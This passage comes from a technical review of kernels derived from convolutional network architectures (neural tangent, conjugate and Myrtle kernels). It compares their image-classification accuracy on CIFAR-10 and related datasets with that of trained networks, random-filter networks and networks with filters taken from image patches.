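| Whole signal, no patches | 0 | 0.5 |
| Patches of width 2, same positions only | 0 | 0.577 |
| Single pixels, all pairs of positions | 1 | 1 |
| Patches of width 2, all pairs of positions | 1 | 0.894 |

Patches without pooling still give the shifted signal a score of 0. Pooling over single pixels removes information about position, but it also removes the pattern, because it keeps only the total brightness, which normalisation then removes. The kernel can match a shifted pattern only when it combines patches with pooling. Nothing in this example is trained, so the reversal comes entirely from the architecture.

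The architecture and σ determine in advance how much weight the kernel gives each kind of patch, both in this example and for real pictures. If only a few kinds of patch distinguish cats from dogs, the kernel cannot emphasise them, whereas a trained network can change its filters to do so.

### Training every layer: the neural tangent kernel

The conjugate kernel corresponds to training only the last layer. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, derived the kernel for training all of them. Collect all the weights in one long list w and write the output as f(w, x). Gradient descent in very small steps on the squared error ½ Σⱼ (f(w, xⱼ) − yⱼ)² moves the weights at the rate

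dw/dt = −Σⱼ (f(w, xⱼ) − yⱼ) ∇f(w, xⱼ)

where ∇f lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. By the chain rule, the output on any picture x changes at the rate ∇f(w, x) · dw/dt, which is

df(w, x)/dt = −Σⱼ (f(w, xⱼ) − yⱼ) Θ(x, xⱼ), with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x) · ∇f(w, x′)

Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Its feature for each weight is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. Two images are similar under Θ if the same small changes to the weights move both outputs in the same direction. If we train only the last layer, the features are just the entries of the representation φ(x), and Θ reduces to the conjugate kernel.

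If Θ stayed the same throughout training, the equation would describe gradient descent for kernel regression with Θ as the kernel. Starting from an output of zero, the network would end at f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y. Along an eigenvector of the matrix Θ(X, X) with eigenvalue λ, the training error would shrink in proportion to e^(−λt), so the network would learn patterns with large eigenvalues first. Jacot and colleagues offer this as a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the patterns with small eigenvalues, which are more likely to be noise.

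For a fully connected network in the limit of infinite width, they compute Θ layer by layer. Let Σ₁, Σ₂, … be the conjugate kernels of networks with 1, 2, … layers, counting the output layer. Then Θ₁ = Σ₁ and

Θ_{L+1}(x, x′) = Θ_L(x, x′) Σ̇_{L+1}(x, x′) + Σ_{L+1}(x, x′)

Σ̇ is the same expectation as Σ with σ replaced by its derivative. The last term comes from training the last layer, and the product comes from training the layers below it. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) derives the product by writing the derivative with respect to a layer's weights as the signal coming up into the layer multiplied by the error signal coming back down. The inner product of two such derivatives therefore splits into an inner product of upward signals, which converges to Σ, and one of downward signals, which converges to a product of Σ̇ factors.

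For ReLU and inputs of length one, the factor at the first hidden layer is (π − arccos r)/π. With one hidden layer and no constant terms, Θ = r(π − arccos r)/π + σ̂(r), which is 2 for identical inputs. After division by 2, the similarity is 0.471 for inputs with r = 0.5 and 0.159 for inputs at right angles, compared with 0.609 and 0.318 under the conjugate kernel. The NTK is more local here because its similarity falls faster as inputs move apart.

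The convolutional version, CNTK, combines this recursion with the table of position pairs. Arora and colleagues keep a second table for Θ. At each convolutional layer, they multiply it entry by entry with the table for Σ̇, add the table for Σ, and sum over patch offsets. Pooling again averages over pairs of positions.

### Why the tangent kernel stays constant

In a network of ordinary size, Θ depends on the weights, so it is random at the start and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues prove that both effects vanish as the layers become infinitely wide. The initial randomness disappears because, as before, the law of large numbers makes the kernel deterministic (*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, 2023). It is more surprising that the kernel then stays constant during training, since the weights do move.

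Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, explain it with a network that takes a single number x as its input:

f(w, x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢ x)

In the network f(x) = (1/√m) Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢ x), the vᵢ are fixed at +1 or −1, σ is a smooth function such as tanh, and only the wᵢ train. The derivative with respect to wᵢ is vᵢ σ′(wᵢ x) x / √m. Summing the squares of these derivatives gives an average over the m units, so the kernel Θ(x, x) stays about the same size however wide the layer is. The second derivatives measure how much the gradient changes when the weights move. Each wᵢ affects only its own unit, so the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal, with entries vᵢ σ″(wᵢ x) x² / √m, and its largest entry shrinks like 1/√m. At infinite width the curvature is zero and f is linear in the weights, so its gradient and the kernel stay constant during training. Liu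 and colleagues prove the same for deep networks with a linear output layer, and show that a constant tangent kernel is equivalent to linearity in the weights.

The kernel of a wide network stays constant during training because the network's output is almost linear in the weights over the whole distance they travel. A common explanation is that the weights barely move, but Liu and colleagues argue that this is not enough. Each of the m weights moves by only about 1/√m, so the total distance the weight vector travels does not shrink with width. It cannot shrink, because the outputs must move from their random starting values to the labels, and the size of the gradient limits how much they change per unit of distance.

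Jacot and colleagues point out that as a hidden layer widens, the change in any single unit's output during training vanishes, but these small changes together have a significant effect, which is how the lower layers contribute to learning. So the NTK describes a network that trains all its layers but keeps a fixed feature map. Testing the NTK on images therefore measures what training can achieve without feature learning, not whether training the lower layers helps.

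The result holds only if each layer has an explicit factor of 1/√m. Under the scaling that practitioners normally use, the initial tangent kernel grows without limit as the width increases, according to a survey also titled *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022). Liu and colleagues show that the kernel also fails to stay constant if the output passes through a nonlinear function or if the network contains one narrow layer, although gradient descent can still train some such networks.

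The proof by Jacot and colleagues widens the layers one after another and covers a limited training time. Arora and colleagues prove a version for finite-width ReLU networks with equally wide layers, trained to convergence. If the initial output is small and the width is at least some polynomial in the number of examples and several other quantities, the trained network's prediction on a new input is within ε of the prediction from kernel regression with the NTK. Networks of ordinary width can behave quite differently from this limit.

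### What exact kernels cost

For n images of D pixels each, computing the kernel of a convolutional network with pooling takes time proportional to n²D² per layer, because every position in every image must be compared with every position in every other image. All exact kernel methods have the n² factor, but the D² factor comes from pooling. Without pooling, only the entries that compare the same position in both images (p = q) matter, so the time per pair of images grows in proportion to D.

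The images in CIFAR-10 form about 1.8 billion pairs. Each pair has a million position pairs, so a single layer needs almost 2 × 10¹⁵ entries. Shankar and colleagues used only datasets of small images, and their largest kernel table still took about 1,000 GPU hours to compute in 2020. ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, at a typical 224 by 224 pixels, would need about a million times as many entries as CIFAR-10.

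Once the table exists, solving for the predictor takes time proportional to n³. Shankar and colleagues found this manageable on an ordinary workstation for fewer than 100,000 examples.

Random features, such as those of Daniely and colleagues, avoid the table. The power series of a normalised dual activation has non-negative coefficients that add up to 1, so their method uses the coefficients as probabilities. Starting at the skeleton's output node, it draws a power l at random, picks l of the nodes that feed the output node, repeats the procedure at each of them, and multiplies the results. Each feature is a product of a few pixel values, and under a convolutional skeleton those pixels tend to be close together, much as in the local polynomial kernels of 1998. With q such features, the error in the kernel shrinks like 1/√q. Because these skeletons compare each position only with itself,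 the features do not provide the tolerance to shifts that pooling does.

Depth can reduce the number of random features needed. *A Class of Random-Kernel Network Models* (Tian, 2025) constructs functions for which a two-layer composed kernel needs fewer random samples than any one-layer kernel, by an arbitrarily large factor. These functions were built for the proof, and the result may not carry over to photographs.

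Approximating the CNTK with pooling has worked badly. Arora and colleagues used the gradients of random networks with 128 channels as features to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. With 11 layers and pooling over the whole picture, the random features reached 57% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while the exact kernel reached 95%.

The computation required also limits data augmentation for kernel methods. A network can train on a newly altered copy of each picture with almost no extra computation, while a kernel method must treat every copy as another example. Shankar and colleagues estimate that 100 altered copies per picture would make the table 10,000 times larger and could make solving for the predictor a million times slower. They added only mirror images to the training data for their kernels, but also cropped pictures and blanked out parts of them when training their best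 network.

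## How accurate architecture-derived kernels are on images

In 2019 Arora and colleagues ran the first exact test of pooled convolutional kernels on all of CIFAR-10. They computed the CNTKs of architectures with 3 to 21 layers and trained the matching networks, with 1,024 channels each, on the same 50,000 images. To keep the comparison fair, they used squared error for both and left out data augmentation, dropout and other training aids. Half of the architectures had no pooling, and the other half had *global average pooling*, which averages each channel over all positions just before the last layer.

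| Layers | Kernel, no pooling | Network, no pooling | Kernel, global pooling | Network, global pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.47% | 59.97% | 70.47% | 63.81% |
| 4 | 65.52% | 60.20% | 75.93% | 80.93% |
| 6 | 66.03% | 64.11% | 76.73% | 83.75% |
| 11 | 65.90% | 69.48% | 77.43% | 82.92% |
| 21 | 64.09% | 75.57% | 77.08% | 83.30% |

The best kernel, with 11 layers and global pooling, reached 77.43% accuracy, about ten percentage points above the previous best fixed kernel of this type. The corresponding network reached 82.92%.

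In shallow architectures without pooling, the kernel beat the network by two to five points. Part of that lead probably comes from optimisation, because kernel regression solves its equations exactly, whereas the three-layer network did not fit all its training images even after 3,000 passes through them. At 21 layers, the network leads by more than 11 points. Without pooling, depth helps only when the layers are trained. Between 3 and 21 layers, the network gains almost 16 points, while the kernel's accuracy stays within two points of where it started.

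Pooling, by contrast, helps both, adding between 6 and 13 points of accuracy to the kernels and between 4 and 21 to the networks. Arora and colleagues therefore guessed that many techniques that improve networks would also improve kernels. They also took the gap of five or six points between kernels and networks to mean that finite-width networks have some advantage that infinite-width theory does not capture.

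### Pooling as a substitute for shifted copies

Global average pooling helps a fixed kernel so much because it has exactly the same effect on kernel regression as adding every shifted copy of every picture to the training set, as Li, Wang and colleagues proved in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019). Let K be the kernel without pooling, and suppose that shifting two pictures by the same amount leaves their similarity unchanged, which holds if the pictures wrap around at the edges. When the training set contains all the shifted copies T(xᵢ), the equations that determine the weights are the same for every copy of picture i, so all its copies get the same weight. Training on the copies is therefore the same as using a new kernel, the sum of K(T(xᵢ), x) over all shifts T, which is the pooled kernel up to a constant. This equivalence is exact, whereas it was only approximate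 for the support vector machines trained on shifted digits. Using the pooled kernel saves a lot of computation, since a CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 possible shifts and the enlarged training set would hold 51 million pictures.

The theorem also explains why global pooling is not ideal. A large shift with wrap-around can split a dog between opposite edges of the picture, and a classifier gains little from learning that this is still a dog. Li and colleagues therefore allowed only shifts of up to c pixels in each direction, which they called *local average pooling*. An eight-layer conjugate kernel scored 65.5% with no pooling, 77.9% with global pooling and 80.8% with c = 16. Adding mirror images of the training pictures raised this to 82.2%. On FashionMNIST, where the clothes are already centred, c = 4 worked best, so the right amount of tolerance to shifts is prior knowledge that differs between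 datasets.

In these experiments the conjugate kernel was slightly more accurate than the CNTK, whose best score with mirror images was 81.4%. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, 2020), a large comparison of wide networks and kernels, also found that conjugate kernels frequently beat tangent kernels. These results are evidence against the idea that training the lower layers helps in itself. The tangent kernel describes a network whose layers are all trained but whose features don't change, and on these photographs it is no more accurate than the conjugate kernel, which describes a network with only its last layer trained.

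Li and colleagues reached 88.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by first passing each image through 2,048 small filters sampled from the training images, so the kernel's input depends on the training data but not on the labels. They said this matched AlexNet's accuracy and was the best result they knew of for a classifier that was not a trained neural network.

### The Myrtle kernels

Shankar and colleagues reached slightly higher accuracy without sampled filters by choosing a better architecture. They used 5-, 7- and 10-layer versions of Myrtle, a family of simple networks built only from 3 by 3 convolutions, 2 by 2 average pooling and ReLU. They computed each network's conjugate kernel with the operations on pairs of positions described earlier.

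As a first check they ran several methods on MNIST:

| Method | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Neural tangent kernel, fully connected | 98.6% |
| Conjugate kernel of a ReLU layer, fully connected | 98.8% |
| Gaussian kernel | 98.8% |
| Gaussian kernel on the outputs of Gabor filters | 99.4% |
| LeNet-5 | 99.2% |
| Convolutional kernel network | 99.6% |
| Myrtle5 kernel | 99.5% |
| Myrtle5 network | 99.5% |

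Gabor filters are hand-designed detectors of edges and stripes. The three methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged make 120 to 140 mistakes on the 10,000 test digits, and every method with some local structure makes 80 or fewer. The Myrtle5 kernel and the Myrtle5 network have the same score, so training the representation adds no visible benefit. Prior knowledge therefore accounts for the whole gap on digits, although the scores are so close to 100% that a small benefit from training would be hard to detect.

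Photographs leave more room. A Gaussian kernel scored 57.4% on CIFAR-10, and the Myrtle kernels and networks scored as follows:

| Architecture and training pictures | Fixed kernel | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Myrtle5 | 85.8% | 89.8% |
| Myrtle7 | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| Myrtle10 | 87.5% | 91.2% |
| Myrtle10, Gaussian variant of the kernel | 88.2% | 91.2% |
| Myrtle10, mirror images added | 89.8% | 93.4% |
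| Myrtle10, mirror images, crops and cutout | too expensive | 96.0% |

Cutout, in the last row, blanks out part of each training picture. The Gaussian variant replaces the ReLU layer's similarity function with e^(r − 1), which Shankar and colleagues found slightly faster and more stable to compute and also used for the 89.8% result. The Gaussian kernel doesn't correspond exactly to the ReLU network beside it, so the strictly matched comparison is 87.5% for the kernel and 91.2% for the network.

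Going from 5 to 10 layers improves the kernel by 1.7 points and the network by 1.4, and the gap between them stays close to 4 points throughout. In this family, an architecture that makes a better kernel also makes a better network. However, the extra depth may not be essential to the kernel. *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021) reports that kernels built from an exponential function on patches were about as accurate as the Myrtle10 kernel with only two or three layers, provided that the two-layer ones used larger patches in the second layer. A variant that skipped positions instead of averaging over them stayed below 40% accuracy with 10,000 training images. This suggests that local patches and averaging account for most of the kernels' accuracy, as they did in the four-pixel example.

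### Dividing up the gap

Without augmentation, the trained Myrtle10 network is 33.8 points more accurate than the Gaussian kernel. Replacing the Gaussian kernel with the Myrtle10 kernel gains 30.8 of these points, and training the representation gains the other 3.0. By this measure, the architecture accounts for 91% of the gap. The 3.0-point gain from training amounts to 300 test images and is still too large to be chance, which would move such a score by about 0.3 points.

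Training accounts for more of the improvement when error rates are compared by ratio instead of by percentage points. The error rate falls from 42.6% for the Gaussian kernel to 11.8% for the Myrtle10 kernel and 8.8% for the network, so the architecture cuts errors by a factor of 3.6 and training cuts the remaining ones by a factor of 1.3. A 3-point improvement would remove only 7% of the Gaussian kernel's mistakes, but it removes a quarter of the Myrtle10 kernel's. Ratios reflect the fact that the last mistakes are usually the hardest to remove. On a logarithmic scale, training accounts for about a fifth of the total reduction, twice its share of the points. Points show how many more pictures a network gets right, while ratios are usually more useful for comparing two already accurate systems.

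The order of the two steps matters as well. Shankar and colleagues did not train a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, so their results allow only one order, in which the architecture comes first and takes the credit for anything that either change could have achieved alone. Lee's study included both kinds of architecture, and Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, list its scores on CIFAR-10 with augmented training pictures:

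| Architecture | Fixed kernel | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 62.4% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, with global average pooling | 84.8% | 86.7% |

Changing the architecture first gains 22.4 points, and training then adds 1.9. Training first gains 7.0 points, and changing the architecture then adds 17.3. The share of the gap credited to training is therefore 8% or 29%, depending on the order. Training helps the fully connected network more because it has more left to learn. In the 2017 comparison by Daniely and colleagues, training instead hurt the fully connected network and helped the convolutional one. That comparison used much smaller networks, and the trained networks in Lee's table benefited from a large learning rate and from weight decay, which keeps the weights small. With a small learning rate and no weight decay, Lee's convolutional network scored 84.4%, slightly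 below its kernel.

Architecture accounts for the larger part in both orders, by a factor of at least two. The smaller part includes every difference between a network of ordinary size, trained in all its layers, and an infinitely wide one that trains only its last layer. These differences include changing features, finite width, the optimiser and weight decay. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (Sernau, 2024) argues that tangent kernels perform poorly at least partly because they assume plain gradient descent, and reports that a version based on Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, closes the gap. This bears only indirectly on the Myrtle kernels, because they are conjugate kernels and Shankar and colleagues solved for their weights exactly. The result is still a reason not to treat the 3.0 points as a direct measurement of feature learning.

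The 3.0-point gap between the kernel and the network may also be slightly too small. Two adjustments to the kernel method together raised its CIFAR-10 scores by about half a point. One of them, worth about 0.3 points, mixes each training picture's true label with the label the method predicts for it from all the other training pictures. Shankar and colleagues chose the proportions based on test-set accuracy. They found that the same setting also helped on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newer and harder photographs of the same ten classes, so the improvement was probably not just a quirk of the test set. On CIFAR-10.1 the kernel scored 75.1% and the network 79.9%, a gap of 4.8 points, which grew to 6.5 points with mirror images.

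### Whitening

The Myrtle kernels depend heavily on *ZCA whitening*, a preprocessing step applied to the images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so most of the variation between photographs consists of broad patches of light and dark. These patches dominate the inner products between raw images, and the fine detail that separates a cat's ear from a dog's contributes very little. ZCA whitening finds the directions in which the training images vary, rescales them to have roughly equal variance, and rotates the result back to pixel coordinates, so that it still looks like a picture but with sharper edges.

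In symbols, let Σ = UDUᵀ be the covariance matrix of the d pixel values over the training set, where the columns of U are the directions of variation and the diagonal matrix D holds the variances. Whitening multiplies each picture by

W = U (D + ε t I)^(−1/2) Uᵀ

where t is the average of the variances and I is the identity matrix. Without the ε term, directions with almost no variance, which are mostly noise, would be enlarged as much as the others. Adlam and colleagues used ε = 0.1 for the Myrtle kernels and 3 for a convolutional kernel without pooling.

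Shankar and colleagues repeated the Myrtle5 experiment with ordinary standardisation of the pixel values in place of whitening:

| Myrtle5 | With whitening | Without whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | 85.8% | 77.7% |
| Trained network | 89.8% | 87.8% |

Without whitening, the kernel loses 8.1 points and the network 2.0, so the gap grows from 4.0 points to 10.1. About half a point of the kernel's loss comes from also leaving out the two adjustments. The network probably loses less because its first layers can learn filters that respond to fine detail and ignore overall brightness, which a fixed kernel cannot do.

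Whitening is a preprocessing step computed from the training images without their labels, so it is neither part of the architecture nor training in the usual sense. It resembles the compression step in the Fisher-vector systems, which also came from unlabelled patches. Training the representation adds about 10 points of accuracy for this architecture on unwhitened images, but 4 on whitened ones. People who know that whitening helps can therefore use a few lines of linear algebra to supply part of this gain before training.

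### More classes and fewer pictures

CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10, at the same size, but divides them into 100 classes instead of 10, so each class has a tenth as many examples. Shankar and colleagues ran their best kernel on it and trained the Myrtle10 network on it with and without batch normalisation.

| Myrtle10 on CIFAR-100 | Original pictures | Mirror images added |
|---|---|---|
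| Fixed kernel | 65.3% | 68.2% |
| Network | 64.7% | 71.4% |
| Network with batch normalisation | 70.3% | 74.7% |

On the original images, the kernel and the plain network are almost equally accurate. Shankar and colleagues suspected that the network was hard to train on this dataset, and its 5.6-point gain from batch normalisation supports this. With batch normalisation, the network is more accurate than the kernel by 5.0 points on the original images and by 6.5 points with mirror images. A tie between a kernel and a network can therefore mean that the network was poorly trained.

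Fixed kernels should do best on very small training sets, where prior knowledge can substitute for examples. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, trained a 14-layer CNTK and the 34-layer network ResNet-34 on between 10 and 1,280 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pictures and tested both on the full test set. The CNTK was more accurate at every size up to 640 pictures. Its lead was largest at 320 pictures, where it reached 36.6% accuracy against 33.2% for ResNet-34. At 1,280 pictures ResNet-34 was ahead by 0.3 points, which is less than the variation between random draws.

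Shankar and colleagues replied with the Myrtle networks and kernels on subsets of the same sizes, averaging over 20 random draws:

| Training pictures | CNTK, 14 layers | Myrtle5 network | Myrtle5 network, batch norm. | Myrtle5 kernel | Myrtle10 kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.3% | 11.3% | 19.6% | 17.2% | 19.2% |
| 40 | 21.3% | 12.2% | 27.5% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 160 | 30.5% | 20.4% | 40.0% | 38.6% | 41.9% |
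| 640 | 42.6% | 43.4% | 56.0% | 53.5% | 57.6% |
| 1,280 | 48.9% | 53.3% | 61.9% | 60.5% | 64.4% |

The Myrtle5 network without batch normalisation is far less accurate than the CNTK when trained on up to 160 images. Adding batch normalisation makes the network more accurate than both the CNTK and the kernel derived from its own architecture at every training-set size. Shankar and colleagues concluded that well-tuned networks outperform kernels on small samples too.

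The Myrtle5 network beats its matching kernel by one or two points at most training-set sizes. But the best kernel, Myrtle10, beats the batch-normalised Myrtle5 network from 80 images upwards, and leads by 2.5 points at 1,280. The table doesn't include a Myrtle10 network on these subsets, so we can't tell whether it would have regained the lead. Accuracy differs several times more between kernels than between a kernel and its own network. With 1,280 images, the Myrtle10 kernel is more than 15 points better than the CNTK.

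### Augmentation and millions of pictures

Kernels look worst when the best Myrtle kernel, at 89.8%, is compared with the augmented network, at 96.0%. Until Adlam and colleagues spread the computation over many machines, it was unclear how much of this gap arose because augmenting kernels takes so much computation. They calculated the table of similarities in blocks of 5,000 by 5,000 pictures and found the weights with *conjugate gradients*, a method that improves a guess step by step and needs the table only to multiply it by a vector. Their largest table, for 5 million pictures, took up about 100 terabytes. Even the ordinary CIFAR-10 table takes around 300 GPU hours to compute for a Myrtle kernel, compared with less than a minute for an RBF kernel.

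The augmentation experiment expanded the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures twentyfold with random changes to colour, contrast and brightness, followed by crops and mirror images. A retuned Myrtle10 kernel reached 91.2%, the highest score for a fixed kernel at the time and 1.4 points more than the earlier kernel had scored with mirror images alone. The network gained 2.6 points when it went from mirror images to the full set of augmentations, so its lead over the kernel grew from 3.6 points to 4.8. It made fewer than half as many errors as the kernel (4.0% against 8.8%). On the harder CIFAR-10.1 pictures, the kernel scored 79.4% and the network 89.8%.

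This amount of augmentation therefore does not close the gap. The comparison was uneven, though, because the kernel had 20 fixed versions of each picture and no cutout, while Shankar and colleagues trained their network for 400 passes with new changes to the pictures on each pass. Adlam and colleagues expected further gains from more data.

Their results also support the theorem about pooling. For a convolutional kernel without pooling, twentyfold augmentation gave 81.3% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for an earlier method that averaged the predictions of many kernels, each trained on its own set of altered copies. The fully connected kernel rose only from 62.4% to 64.1%. Altered copies, which include shifted ones, are most useful to a kernel that already has local patches and lacks only tolerance to shifts.

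Adlam and colleagues also used millions of new training pictures from CIFAR-5m, which were produced by a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. Beyond the smallest training sets, the squared error on test pictures followed a power law, proportional to n^(−α) for n training pictures, over four to five orders of magnitude. The exponent α was lowest for the fully connected kernel, higher for the convolutional kernel without pooling, and highest for the Myrtle kernel. The kernels with more built-in structure therefore improved faster with more data, and their advantage grew over this range. With 2 million synthetic pictures, the fully connected kernel scored 69.9% on CIFAR-10's test set, 18 points below what the Myrtle10 kernel had achieved with 50,000 real ones.

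Trained on 1.6 million synthetic pictures, the Myrtle10 kernel scored 89.1% on the CIFAR-10 test set, and a ResNet-18 trained on the same pictures scored 89.0%. This is the closest that a fixed kernel has come to a modern network on a large training set. The tie is hard to interpret, though, because both scores are about seven points below that of the Myrtle10 network trained with data augmentation on real photographs. The quality of the synthetic pictures may be limiting both models.

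The highest fixed-kernel accuracy on CIFAR-10 still appears to be 91.2%. *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (2024) cites it as the best result for architecture-derived kernels, and reaches 94.5% with kernels that adapt to the labels. The networks above 99% in Misiakiewicz's table are about eight points more accurate than the best fixed kernel. Moving from the Gaussian kernel to the best fixed kernel covers four fifths of the accuracy gap to those networks and reduces errors by a factor of 4.8, while the remaining step reduces errors by a factor of about nine. Those networks also differ from the Myrtle networks in architecture and training data, so the second factor cannot be attributed entirely to training the representation.

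There is much less evidence on larger pictures. Adlam and colleagues tested a kernel on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training pictures of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 of ImageNet's classes. It scored 44.7%, between the published results without augmentation for two trained networks, 43.1% for a ResNet-18 and 45.4% for the newer ConvMixer-16. The kernel was more accurate at full resolution than on pictures shrunk to 32 by 32, and improved faster with more data. Full ImageNet has five times as many classes and, at the usual resolution, twelve times as many pixels per picture. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (2021) notes that nobody seemed to have tested the kernels of Li and Shankar on it, and nobody appears to have run an exact kernel of this kind on it since.

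## Networks whose filters are random or set by hand

Exact kernels derived from network architectures take too much computation to run on full ImageNet. Freezing the filters of an ordinary-sized network and training only its last layer takes less computation and still leaves the representation untrained. The filters can be random numbers, image patches or hand-designed wave patterns. A network with frozen random filters is a finite sample from its architecture's conjugate kernel, so it has sampling error that the exact kernel avoids. A low score may therefore be due to having too few filters rather than to leaving them untrained.

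### Random filters and a trained classifier

Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009), in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, trained networks on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, with 30 pictures per class. Each stage of their best network convolves its input with a bank of 9 by 9 filters, applies tanh, and takes absolute values. It then rescales each output by the strength of its neighbours (contrast normalisation) and averages over nearby positions. A linear classifier uses the output of the last stage. The accuracies below are for networks with two stages.

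| Steps after the filters | Random filters, frozen | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value, contrast normalisation, average pooling | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Absolute value, average pooling | 33.7% | 59.5% |
| Average pooling only | 8.8% | 29.7% |

Training adds under 2 points to the best design and more than 20 to the other two. Average pooling alone does badly because a filter's positive and negative outputs largely cancel, leaving an average close to zero. Taking absolute values before pooling prevents this. A two-stage system that started from hand-designed Gabor filters reached 55.8%, no better than one with random filters.

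Caltech-101 has only about 3,000 training pictures at this setting. Jarrett and colleagues also used NORB, which has 24,300 training photographs of toy animals, people, aeroplanes, cars and trucks. With few labelled examples, the network with random filters was about as accurate as the trained one. As they added examples, the trained network's error fell to 5.6%, while the error of the network with random filters stayed high. They concluded that random filters do well only when the training set is very small. The lecture slides *Neural networks* reproduce these results and likewise state that architecture matters most when data are scarce.

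That conclusion was too strong for NORB. The network had only 24 feature maps in its second stage, which limited the classifier however many examples it had. *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) reported an error of 4.8% on NORB with a single layer of 48 random filters, lower than the error of the trained network of 2009.

Saxe and colleagues also explained why random filters work at all. Their units square the outputs of a filter f at all positions in a region x and add them up. If the filter wraps around at the edges, the sum can be written in terms of frequencies, where convolution becomes multiplication. Up to a constant,

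p(x) = Σ_ω |F(ω)|² |X(ω)|²

where F and X are the Fourier transforms of f and x. For an input of fixed length, the sum of |X(ω)|² is fixed. The input that excites the unit most therefore puts everything into the one frequency where |F(ω)| is largest, which makes it a pattern of regular stripes. The formula contains only the size of X(ω) and not its phase, so it makes no difference where the stripes begin. Any filter gives a unit that prefers stripes of a certain width and direction and ignores their position, even a filter made of noise. Without wrap-around, stripes are still nearly optimal, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a region of n by n pixels.

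### Random scores as a guide to trained scores

To see what training adds, Saxe and colleagues tested 11 single-layer designs with different filter sizes, pooling sizes and spacings on small greyscale versions of NORB and CIFAR-10. Using the same random filters at every position gave accuracy 3.8 points higher on NORB and 1.5 points higher on CIFAR-10 than drawing new ones for each position. The infinite-width calculation gives a reason to expect this, because sharing filters changes the kernel when a network pools.

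Training the same designs, first without labels and then with them, improved every one. On greyscale CIFAR-10, the best trained network reached 59.5%, the best random network 53.2%, and a linear classifier on the pixels 28.2%. The best random network therefore gained 25 points over the linear classifier, compared with 31 for the best trained network. However, many trained networks were less accurate than random networks with better filter and pooling sizes.

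The scores with random weights also correlated with the scores after training. Training only the three designs with the best random scores would have found the best trained design on both datasets. Scoring a design this way on CIFAR-10 took one hour instead of 28. Saxe and colleagues used these scores to choose the first layer of a two-layer network, which raised its trained accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. Daniely and colleagues later recommended choosing among architectures by training the last layer.

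Saxe and colleagues did not know whether the correlation would hold for deeper networks. Amid, Anil and colleagues tested this in *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022), with architectures ranging from a two-layer fully connected network to a 200-layer ResNet. They gave each network a single output, re-drew its random weights 3,072 times, and used the 3,072 outputs as features for a linear classifier. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these features beat the raw pixels for every architecture, and the architectures ranked in roughly the same order as they did after training without data augmentation.

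Removing either of two common parts of a ResNet affected random features and trained networks differently. Removing residual connections from ResNet-18 made its random features worse but hardly affected the trained network. Removing batch normalisation made the trained network worse but did not change the random features, because batch normalisation does nothing at its starting values. A random network's score measures what its wiring computes, so it does not capture the benefit of parts that mainly make training easier.

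Amid and colleagues also varied the number of random features. Accuracy rose with the number for every architecture except a purely linear one, and the ranking of the architectures stayed about the same. Accuracy with random features is thus a reasonable way to compare architectures, but at any practical width it underestimates how accurate each architecture could be without training.

### Filters taken from unlabelled pictures

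Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, replaced random filters with typical pieces of photographs. For CIFAR-10, their method works as follows:

1. Cut patches of 6 by 6 pixels from random places in the training pictures, even out their brightness and contrast, and whiten them.
2. Group the patches with *K-means*, an algorithm that places K centres so that each patch lies close to one of them.
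3. For the patch at each position in a picture, compute its distance z_k to every centre k, and set feature k to max(0, μ − z_k), where μ is the average of the K distances.
4. Add up each feature over each quarter of the picture, which gives 4K numbers, and train a linear SVM on them.

Only the last step uses the labels. The method reached 77.9% on CIFAR-10 with 1,600 centres and 79.6% with 4,000, more than any earlier published result, including those of deeper networks. More elaborate ways of finding the features without labels reached only 72% to 73% with 1,600 features. Small design decisions mattered just as much. Taking patches at every second position lowered accuracy by at least 3 points, and using a cruder third step that records only the nearest centre lowered it by 9.

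Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, then changed the source of the filters and kept the rest of the pipeline fixed. For each filter d and patch x, they computed max(0, d · x − α) and max(0, −d · x − α) with a fixed threshold α. These are ordinary ReLU units, so the whole system is a convolutional network with one layer of frozen filters. These are its cross-validation scores on CIFAR-10 with 1,600 filters:

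| Source of the filters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 73.2% |
| Random patches from the training pictures | 78.1% |
| Seven methods of learning filters without labels | 76.7% to 79.4% |

Using random image patches as filters instead of random numbers adds 5 points to accuracy, and learning the filters from the patches adds about one more at best. Increasing the number of filters to 6,000 raised test accuracy to 81.5%, then the best known result on CIFAR-10. Adding layers without using labels helped little. In *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*, Coates and Ng reached 82.0% with a multi-layer version.

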